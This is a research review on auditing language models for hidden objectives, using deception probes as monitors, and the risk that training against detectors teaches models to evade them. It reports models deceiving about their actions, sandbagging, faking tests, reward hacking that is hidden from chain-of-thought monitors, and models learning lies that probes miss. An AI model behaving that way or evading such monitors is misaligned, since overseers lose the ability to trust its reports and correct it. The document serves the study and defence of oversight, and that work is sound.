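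Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in small models by seven methods. The quirks were a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to bring up submarines in military discussions. In the most realistic method, they altered some of the preference data used to train OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its full training process, and then repeated that stage of training. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method had planted it. Differences in what auditors found would then reflect the method rather than the quirk's strength.

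An auditor using a tool that describes activations identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk came from OLMo's own preference training. The team also trained 96 fresh models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk, and the average for these was 16.3%. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the tool's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

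These models have only about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is a poor proxy for a concealed goal. But Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that enter earlier in training to be even harder to find. Their results also generally got worse when the auditor had no earlier version of the model to compare against. If objectives that nobody planted are similarly diffuse, AuditBench overstates how well internal tools would detect them.

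Clumsy planting can apparently make an objective harder to read as well as easier. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that fine-tuning often damages a model's ability to hold an ordinary conversation. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in those that had kept more of their general ability. Its success had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. A naturally trained model would escape the damage but would also lack the narrow theme, so these experiments don't settle, for every tool, whether planted objectives are easier or harder to read overall than natural ones.

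### Behaviours that nobody planted

Auditing models that nobody has tampered with is the most direct answer to doubts about realism. Comparing models can suggest where to look. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the approach to models with different designs, which helps when there is no suitable earlier version to compare against. It presents its findings as leads that an auditor must check by other means.

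Once an auditor suspects a particular behaviour, a method from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, can test the suspicion. The auditor trains the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but updates only a small random share p of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. The measure is

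R = (behaviour after training a share p) / (behaviour after training all of them)

Sandbagging models gave themselves away in a similar manner, by improving sharply after a single example.

Kane and colleagues first tried the method on five pairs of models. Much like the coding agent, one model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers, while the other always behaved well. The researchers couldn't distinguish the two models in a pair using ten kinds of prompting attack, but they could in all five pairs by training 5% of the weights. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, though the researchers had chosen those seven because they showed their behaviours clearly.

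The next experiments tested behaviours that had arisen without anyone planting them. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly released model, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. The search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. Similarly, Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and teaching it to do so required training fewer weights than teaching it to answer in Greek.

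This is better evidence about natural behaviours than any number of planted ones, but there are only two cases, and researchers knew about both beforehand. The method needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can't help an auditor find a behaviour they haven't thought of. An auditor would also need a cutoff for R, and would have to test many more clean models to learn how often they exceed it. Neither natural case involves a model that behaves well to protect a goal. A false claim to have run code is visible in the output once someone finds the right prompt, whereas a model with a goal to protect might also change how it responds to the auditor's training.

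## Experiments on detecting deception in single responses

A developer who can't tell what objective a model is pursuing can still check whether its latest response is deceptive. Most experiments on this problem use probes on the model's activations.

### From a probe to a monitor

Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds at each layer, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how later work turned them into safety monitors. For deception, many researchers follow a recipe from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, reproduced it on Llama 3.3 70B. It has five steps:

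1. Collect labelled examples. Each true statement appears twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest.
2. Run the model on the examples and record the activations from one layer, here the 22nd, at the tokens of the statement.
3. Fit a linear probe that gives each token a high score under the dishonest instruction and a low score under the honest one.
4. Combine, or *pool*, the token scores of a response into one number, for instance by averaging them.
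5. Run the monitor on harmless traffic and choose an alarm threshold that only a tolerable share of it exceeds. Casademunt and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary requests. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold would lie just below the tenth-highest score.

The way a monitor pools its token scores can determine whether it detects a short lie. Suppose a coding agent writes a 300-token report and uses ten of those tokens to falsely claim that a test passed. If those ten tokens each score 6 and the rest score 0, the maximum is 6 but the average is only 0.2. However, using the maximum means that a single odd word in a long honest report can trigger a false alarm. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six pooling methods in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Probes that took every token into account did best on their task, and probes that read only the last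 token did consistently badly.

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It does not depend on any threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### What the monitors caught

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect *high-stakes* conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a model's reply could have serious consequences. They used conversations generated by GPT-4o for training and six datasets from other sources for testing. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. Language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well but used roughly a million times as much computation. Because these probes classify the situation and not the model's conduct, a company could use them to find where a faked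 test would matter most, but not to determine whether the agent had faked one.

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested probes on deception itself. Some models respond to harmful requests by pretending to comply. For example, QwQ-32B explained how to synthesise two dangerous-sounding chemicals that do not exist. Such answers fooled every automated judge the team tried that read only the output. The team then trained probes using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method and told three 32-billion-parameter models to fake their answers to harmful requests. The probes flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of the answers to ordinary requests.

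However, all the faked answers concerned harmful topics and the ordinary ones did not, so a probe that only detected harmful topics could have produced the same figures. To rule this out, the team used arithmetic problems with harmful storylines, choosing ones whose harmless versions the model could solve. They told the model to answer harmful questions deceptively. Sometimes it did, and sometimes it just solved the problem, so honest and deceptive answers now covered the same kind of topic. The probe on QwQ-32B reached an F1 score of 96, where 100 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The scores were 73 and 80 on the other two large models, but only 8 on the smallest, which has 4 billion parameters.

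Steering also showed that the probe's direction influences whether QwQ-32B answers dishonestly. When the researchers pushed the model's activations along this direction, they could reduce its rate of wrong answers on these problems to 5% or raise it to 96%.

### What counts as deception

In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples may differ from *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. They know of no set of examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic, and without one, nobody can test whether a detector catches the most dangerous cases.

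One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but it may just have learned that whining gets it outside. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the dog changes tactics when the owner looks sceptical. With a language model, the experimenter could vary what the other party appears to know and check whether the model adapts.

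This doubt applies to some of the best-known early work. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appeared, then used probes to detect when such a model was about to do so. Smith and colleagues note that the follow-up work suggests the misbehavior is a conditioned reflex. These probes are relevant to both monitoring and screening. An alarm is evidence that the model is about to misbehave and that it has a hidden rule, since the same phrase would not make an ordinary model misbehave. The absence of an alarm before the trigger appears is little evidence about whether the model has such a rule.

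Role-play makes labels uncertain in a different way. In one benchmark scenario, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility, knows there may have been a breach, and must answer the President's questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and steady voice while assuring him that everything was secure. The benchmark labels this answer dishonest, but the model may have been writing a lying character, as a novelist does, without trying to fool the reader. A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If Gemini believed the claim, it was being honest even though the claim was false.

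Researchers can avoid some of these problems by labeling responses based on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But this method labels deception as honest if the model doesn't mention it there, so a detector that passes such a test may detect only deception that the model has put into words. Researchers can also train a known belief into the model, but this helps only if they can check that the model has acquired it.

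Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, looked for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. They assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 groups of sources. The label is usually clear from the conversation itself, as when a tool reports a failed test and the assistant then claims that the test passed. This makes labelling much easier, but role-play is still a problem, since a model playing a character may also state things it knows to be false.

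### What a probe responds to

Even with correct labels, a probe may learn something that only correlates with the property it is meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a message about a food delivery as high-stakes because it mentioned an "emergency exit", but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency". The probe also missed requests that described a crime in ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering".

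*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem for deception. Some probes detected that the model had been instructed to deceive, whether or not it then succeeded. Such a probe might still warn of intent to deceive, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular answer is false. Probes trained only on neutral pairs of examples also failed after trivial changes in writing style. Adding four styles to the training data made them work on styles that weren't in it, so more varied examples can stop probes from relying on at least some shortcuts.

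Hollinsworth and colleagues partially checked for this using SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent has an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to complete a hidden one as well. To monitor actions with a probe for false statements, they added a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They wrote the answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes", and compared the probe's scores for the two. If the agent had just worked on the hidden task, "No" was a lie and should have scored higher than "Yes".

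Steps before the agent began the hidden task counted as harmless, even though its instructions already mentioned the task, so a probe that responded only to those instructions would have flagged the early steps too. The best probe still reached an AUROC of 0.987. But the agents were following a researcher's orders, so the result doesn't answer Smith and colleagues' question about deception that a model chooses for its own purposes.

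David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, give a reason to be cautious about assuming that the added question makes the model reflect on its conduct. They studied probes for malicious requests, which classify the user's message rather than the model's behavior. After the message, they inserted a short instruction to classify it, read the activations at the end of the instruction, and then removed the instruction so that the model's reply would not change. They tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. The instruction improved the ranking in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, and the average gain for each of the three models was between 0.6 and 3.8 points out of 100.

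On the two models with clear gains, asking for the labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The request to classify was apparently enough to separate the two kinds of input, even without mentioning malice. Naming the real categories helped mainly at strict false-positive rates. A probe that works well after a question about deception may therefore work partly because of the form of the question.

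### Good rankings and useless alarms

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss every deceptive response when the false positive rate is kept low. Suppose 8% of honest responses score higher than every deceptive response, and the other 92% score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of honest responses exceed will be above every deceptive response, so the monitor will catch none of them.

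Something similar happened in Gao's (2026) tests in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. An agent read a tool result containing planted malicious instructions, and a probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap when they compared what agents told their users with a record of what the agents had done. One agent, for example, reported that it had deleted every eligible thread in an email account, but it had deleted nothing.

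| Source | What the probe looks for | AUROC | Intended false-positive rate | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations | Above 0.91 | 1% | 43% |
| Zhang and colleagues | False claims by agents | 0.979 | 1% | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues | False claims by agents | 0.979 | 5% | 100% |
| Gao | Agents about to obey planted instructions | 0.92 | 5% | 0% |

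The last three rows include few bad cases, with 37 for the false claims and 38 for the planted instructions. The probe for false claims was also at a disadvantage because it read the activations of a second, openly available model that processed the transcripts afterwards, rather than those of the agent that made the claims.

The false-positive rate also depends on what the developer counts. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold per turn, and their agents took an average of 16 turns. If a monitor wrongly flags a share p of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

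1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 16, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 15%. At the same p, a coding agent that makes 50 edits per task would set off a false alarm in about 40% of its honest tasks. Reducing this to 1% would require a monitor that wrongly flags only about one edit in 5,000. Even that rate may produce too many false alarms when bad actions are as rare as in the earlier examples.

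Setting such a strict threshold takes a lot of harmless data. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the chance that more than a fraction α of future harmless cases will exceed it is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, the developer needs 59 cases. A rate below 1% requires 299, and a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995. Fifty edits from one task don't count as fifty independent cases, because their false alarms may share a cause. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 harmless cases, too few to set a threshold for either intended rate.

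More data won't help if future traffic differs from it. For the agents with planted instructions, Gao set another probe's threshold to give false alarms in at most 10% of cases, but it gave them in 18.7% of test cases. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from the setting where a probe would run improved its ranking, but a developer might have trouble finding even 32 confirmed examples of deception.

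### Reading internals or reading the text

A developer could instead have a second language model read each response. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the best such monitor caught 55% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 43% for the best probe. Combining the two methods saved computation. Using a probe for the clear cases and an 8-billion-parameter language model for the 40% whose probe scores were least certain worked as well as having that language model read every conversation.

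On Panfilov and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the probe did about as well as GPT-5 reading the model's chain of thought, with average F1 scores across eight models of 49 and 47, respectively. The probe also scored the tokens of that chain of thought, so it may partly have been detecting a plan the model had already written down. When the chain of thought no longer reflected how the model reached its answer, the probes no longer gave a useful signal.

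Hollinsworth and colleagues report the strongest results in favour of internals. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in hidden tasks than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model. But they did not let the text monitors read the agent's reasoning. They also set each threshold on the same episodes they used to measure detection, so their results do not account for changes in traffic. Commercial providers' monitors did worse partly because the providers' systems blocked many requests.

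Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input using fixed weights, so a reader with the whole input and unlimited computing power could in principle do as well without them. Activations can still help real monitors, which have limited computing power. When Gao added activations to text-based monitors with an intended false-positive rate of 5%, the detection rate rose from 38% to 64% for high-stakes inputs and from 61% to 72% for refusal prediction, but did not improve for planted instructions.

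Gao's argument assumes the model is known, but an auditor may not know what kind of model wrote the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Researchers had trained the goal into only one of them, so the same denial was a lie only when that model gave it. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. No monitor could have separated them by reading the denials alone, so in this case the activations from a single response revealed something about the model's type that the text did not.

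The auditor still had to ask about the right goal, and may not have needed a probe. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The probes had a clearer advantage in monitoring agents' actions. None of these tests used a model trained to evade the probe.

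### Honest responses from a model with a hidden goal

A long record of honest responses limits how often a model can deceive people under the same conditions. In *AgentDecept*, the judges found no deception in 472 runs by Claude Opus 5. If runs are independent and the judges miss nothing, a model that deceived people in 0.6% of runs would still have about a 6% chance of showing no deception in 472 runs.

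More runs won't reveal a goal that is inactive in all of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, when its instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer, and to deny having this goal when asked. With free users, they trained it to behave like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers at a false-positive rate of 2%. When free users asked the same question, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, the same as its false-positive rate.

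The researchers suggest that the model "believes" it has no hidden goal when it is in its role for free users. If so, the probe was right that the response contained no lie, but the same model would still promote Bird Labs to the next enterprise customer. The researchers conclude that probes may not reveal any risk while a harmful persona is inactive, which currently limits their use in audits before release.

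Their probe had similar trouble with a model trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it, barely separating this model's false denials from honest ones (AUROC 0.63). The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, but an auditor would already have to know what the model was hiding to supply that example.

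## What happens when a detector's verdicts are used in training

Nobody had trained the models in those experiments to evade the probes. But a developer who catches a coding agent faking tests will want to train it to stop, and may use the detector's verdicts to do so. This training can reduce the number of alarms either by making the agent work honestly or by changing it in a way that hides the faking from the detector, which researchers call *obfuscation*.

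### How a verdict can put pressure on a model

A held-out detector does not influence training, because the developer never trains the model on the detector's verdicts. All other uses of a verdict affect either the model or which model the developer chooses.

| Use of the verdict | What it affects | Typical of |
|---|---|---|
| Record it and do nothing more | Nothing | Type screening |
| Release only a candidate that passes | Which model the developer releases | Type screening |
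| Subtract a penalty for each flagged response in training | The model's weights, at every step | Action monitoring |
| Let the model know that a detector is running | The model's choices while it works | Action monitoring |

Differences in time and computation explain most of this pattern. A screening team that spends weeks on one verdict can't supply a penalty at every training step, whereas a probe can score every response with very little computation. But a developer could run a quick automated test for hidden objectives on each intermediate version of a model and penalise failures, or log a monitor's alarms without training on them. The risk of obfuscation therefore depends on what the developer does with a verdict, regardless of whether it concerns the model's type or one of its actions.

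The amount of optimization pressure also varies. Choosing one of ten candidates uses ten verdicts. A training run with a penalty may use millions, and each one shifts the weights slightly towards whatever scored well.

### Choosing among candidate models

Suppose half of a developer's candidate models are misaligned, and an audit detects 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones. Out of 100 candidates, 45 aligned models and 5 misaligned ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and the developer needs two attempts on average to get one that passes.

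This assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of producing an aligned model. If every attempt shares the cause of the misalignment, such as a set of programming tasks that rewards faked tests, retraining never removes it. Every candidate is misaligned and has a 10% chance of passing, so one passes after ten attempts on average. The developer ends up with a misaligned model that passed the audit, even though no model has learned to hide anything.

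A developer won't know which situation applies, but the number of failures is a clue. Suppose there is a 10% chance that retraining can't remove the cause, and that otherwise half of the candidates are misaligned. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 12% chance of being misaligned. The chance rises to 27% if the first pass comes on the fifth attempt, and to 83% if it comes on the tenth. If the deployment threshold is 50%, as it was when G = 1, a first pass on the eighth attempt or later would not justify release. An audit report that leaves out the failed attempts therefore omits some of the most important evidence.

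OpenAI rejected a candidate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 and cancelled its release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. A new run might avoid these faults if the earlier reinforcement learning caused them, but if the base model caused them, the next candidates will have them too.

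### The argument for testing without training

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, argues that selection is much safer than a penalty. In its example, a developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce misaligned models, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Any misaligned model that fails would pass after a small change to its weights.

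If the developer tests only finished models and discards those that fail, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

(1 : 9) × (9 : 1) = 1 : 1

or a probability of 50%. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, the post expects the penalty to turn detectable misaligned models into undetectable ones, so the probability stays at about 10%. It compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob puts the sentence on a poster round the corner, so people who speak no French look up the translation before they reach him.

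The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the post presents the 10% as an intuition about how training would go. It also concedes that selection achieves little when aligned models are rare and tests are weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass a test as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing five such tests would raise that to about 24% if the tests' errors were independent.

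One reader objected that the training ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, since alignment may be easy enough for many of them to work or so hard that almost none do. Developers also use the scores of earlier attempts to choose the next idea, which makes selection more like training. The post accepts this, but notes that machine-learning researchers select models this way all the time and find it much less prone to gaming than training on the score.

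A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, denies that selection is always better. For any method of training,

odds(aligned | pass) = P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) × odds(aligned)

Training on the test usually makes it less reliable, because more misaligned models learn to pass, but it may also produce more aligned models. Suppose the penalty for failing makes the test useless, so that every model passes. In the forum's example, the developer still does better than by using the test only to select models if the penalty raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. The penalty would also save money, because without it only 18% of candidates pass and the developer has to train between five and six models on average. In the reply's hypothetical, each training run costs $10 billion.

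The reply predicts that a penalty will help most early in training, when the model's values may still be changing and it is too weak to fake a pass. Later, the same penalty may only teach the model to fake one. The reply also recommends using repeated attempts to learn which training ideas are bad and drop them, rather than drawing from the same list until something passes. Neither post reports an experiment, so evidence on how far a penalty produces honesty or obfuscation has to come from people who have tried it.

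### Penalising written reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a monitor's verdicts in training in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025). According to Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), the team put the monitor into the reinforcement learning of a model that writes out its reasoning. The monitor read this chain of thought, and the training penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to *reward hack*, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task, as when a coding agent fakes a test. The researchers used their own knowledge of whether the model had cheated only to evaluate the result, not to set the reward.

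The model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, and the researchers found reward hacking that the monitor missed. A developer who saw only the monitor's verdicts would have concluded that the training had worked.

This monitor read text, not activations, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe would fail in the same way. It does show that a developer can lose evidence by penalising its source. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that training normally rewards a model's outputs and doesn't directly supervise its reasoning or activations. Both may therefore contain information that training rewards the model for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. If the developer penalises the reasoning too, training also rewards keeping that information out of the reasoning.

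A model's reasoning can be uninformative even when it isn't trained directly. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. The models often gave false arguments for these answers and didn't mention the hints.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave varied the conditions of training with a probe to find out when it produced honesty. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. "Deceptive" means only that the answer contradicts the information the model was given. In one example, an app's internal log records that the app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

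Cundy and Gleave imagine a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a deceptive answer unless something alerts them to the lie, and expensive reviewers always prefer the truth. The company has expensive reviewers label 5% of the examples and trains a probe on those labels. The probe then checks the remaining examples, and an expensive reviewer looks at any answer it flags. They simulated the reviewers with fixed values of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. With these values, a reviewer chooses an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

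The probe makes lying riskier but doesn't remove the reason to lie. If it catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without knowing which lies it will catch earns an average of

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth gets a reward of 1, so indiscriminate lying gets a higher average reward only if the probe catches fewer than a third of lies. A model that can find the kinds of lie the probe misses gets 2, however small a share of lies those are.

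Whether the model found lies that worked depended heavily on the training method. *GRPO*, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score best, so the model can discover such lies. *DPO* trains on fixed pairs of answers that the model did not write, which gives it much less chance to try different answers. The main experiments used a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters.

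| Method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Trained model's responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly when the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The model then lied in answer to most questions, and almost none of those lies triggered the probe at the threshold used in training. A 70% detection rate is well above the one-third at which indiscriminate lying stops increasing reward, so the model must have been telling lies that the probe was more likely to miss. With DPO, lying increased only gradually as the probe got worse, and stayed below 25% for realistic detection rates.

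A third condition was how closely training held the model to an earlier, honest version of itself. GRPO maximised

reward − β × (difference from the earlier model)

where the difference is a standard measure called the KL divergence. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a value of β below 0.05 produced undetected lies about 90% of the time, and larger values brought lying down towards zero. When the probe caught about 90%, β made much less difference.

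The probe was still of some use despite the evasion. Many of the lies that passed the training threshold scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms. But the developer would need new labelled examples to discover this, because the error rates measured before training no longer applied.

The experiment provides less evidence about internals than its use of a probe suggests. Cundy and Gleave ran the probe on the original model's activations, even for text that the trained model had written. The trained model could therefore evade the probe only by writing different text, and the results don't show whether training would have changed what a probe detects in the trained model's own activations. The models were also fairly honest at the start, and all the results come from one dataset.

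Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and they see reasons why deception could rise or fall with model size. Probes tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn what the probe misses, and developers of recent reasoning models use lower values of β. Using a more accurate model of the reviewers' preferences in GRPO generally led to more deception at the same detection rate, which suggests that models trained more effectively would exploit the same probe more fully.

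### Changes in activations

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to the coding agent's. They trained models on programming tasks where hardcoding the answers to test cases arose naturally, and penalised responses that a deception probe flagged. They note that earlier studies of obfuscation used artificial settings that directly rewarded harmful output. Obfuscation also appeared in this more natural setting, but a strong enough penalty for flagged responses, combined with a strong enough constraint to stay close to the original model, could keep the model honest.

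They also separated two things that can go wrong with a probe. The model's activations drifted during reinforcement learning, sometimes until deceptive text no longer triggered the probe, and this happened with or without a penalty. The penalty itself encouraged only changes in what the model wrote. They show that theory predicts this for *policy gradient* methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning, in which each update to the weights is proportional to

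reward × gradient of log P(response)

A probe's penalty changes only the reward, a single number that contains no information about how to change the model's activations to lower the probe's score. The penalty still makes flagged responses less likely. A method that adjusted the weights directly to lower the probe's score would not have this protection against the model learning to evade the probe.

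Activations drift during training even when the probe isn't used in it, so holding a probe out doesn't keep it accurate. A developer has to test it again on the trained model and may have to refit it. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* warns that activation monitors built on artificial examples may fail on text that the model produces itself. Refitting therefore works best with confirmed examples of the current model's misconduct, which are scarce.

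Written reasoning may also become less informative even when training includes no penalty. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of its leading models did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published by Pachocki and colleagues in November 2026, measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write when reasoning in writing. Better pretraining and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase the second. These are indirect measures of monitorability, but the researchers expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

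These abilities also limit what a model can do if it knows it is being watched. Knowing about a monitor can change a model's actions without any further training, but to get misconduct past the monitor, the model must also control whatever the monitor reads. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents the limits on that control as reassuring. Anthropic similarly regards activations as difficult for a model to control, so a model that knew about a probe might behave better while it was watched and still be unable to hide what it was considering.

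Models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Exame reports on an OpenAI study that checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, such suspicions appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of OpenAI's coding agent. A written suspicion doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, and a model may have suspicions that it doesn't write down.

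### Whether to train on internals

The strictest policy is never to train on a detector that the developer intends to rely on. The forum post about validation supports this policy for misalignment detectors in general, and OpenAI supports it for written reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), say automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The graders can still penalise a faked test, but they have to recognise it from the agent's actions. The guidelines are recommendations for training and don't show that every past run followed them.

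Such a rule is easy to break by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting this happen more than once, but adds that the company's risk report did not rely much on being able to monitor reasoning. It also warns that if developers use the affected models to start off the reasoning of later ones, some of the obfuscation could carry over. Training one model against a detector can therefore make the detector less reliable on later models. A developer who wants to claim that a detector was held out of training needs records of how the reward was calculated and where the training text came from.

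A less strict policy is to train on some detectors and hold others out. Cundy and Gleave recommend this check for anyone who uses a lie detector in training, along with a detection rate above 90%, a training method that limits exploration, and a strong constraint to keep the model close to a trusted one. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, and two detectors each catch 90% of these and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. Each detector flags about 1,890 responses. The developer then trains the model against one detector until that detector flags only about 1,000. If the model has become honest, the held-out detector will also flag about 1,000. If the model is still deceptive and the detectors rely on different evidence, the held-out detector will still flag about 1,890.

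The check fails if both detectors have the same weakness, because the held-out one then also falls to about 1,000. Two probes trained on the same examples could easily share a weakness. Even quite different tools can weaken together. In AuditBench, the tools that use model internals lost their advantage over chat on models trained not to confess. A developer could measure this problem by training models with planted objectives against one detector, then testing how well the others find any remaining misbehaviour.

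Some researchers would deliberately train on internals. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that developers who can detect misalignment could study ways to remove it "by iterating (or even training) against our detectors", and that this is more useful when the detector is more robust. A reader replied that this would probably produce misalignment the detector can no longer catch. Taufeeque and colleagues' results support a limited version of Redwood's proposal, and they conclude that probes are viable training signals for tasks prone to reward hacking.

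Given their evidence and Cundy and Gleave's, it is hard to defend the claim that training on a detector always fails. But in both experiments the researchers could recognise deception without the probe, which is how they knew which settings had produced honesty. A developer can likewise recognise faked tests by reviewing the code. For a hidden objective, the detector may be the only evidence available, in which case the developer could not tell whether a penalty had removed the objective or taught the model to hide it from the detector. The case for keeping detectors out of training is therefore much stronger for screening than for monitoring misconduct that someone can verify. The cryptographic limits on detection show that concealment is possible, but not that a penalty would produce it, so they don't settle the matter.

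### Responding without weakening the detector

When a monitor catches a faked test, blocking the edit or asking a person to review it doesn't change the model's weights, so the monitor remains as informative as before. That can change if the developer later trains on records of the agent's work. If the developer removed the flagged records, the only fakes left in the training data would be those the monitor missed, and the next model would learn from them.

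Having a person confirm each alarm before any penalty is applied protects honest edits from false alarms, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because undetected fakes are still rewarded. Cundy and Gleave imagined a company that sends flagged answers to expensive reviewers, and many of the models trained with GRPO still learned to evade the probe.

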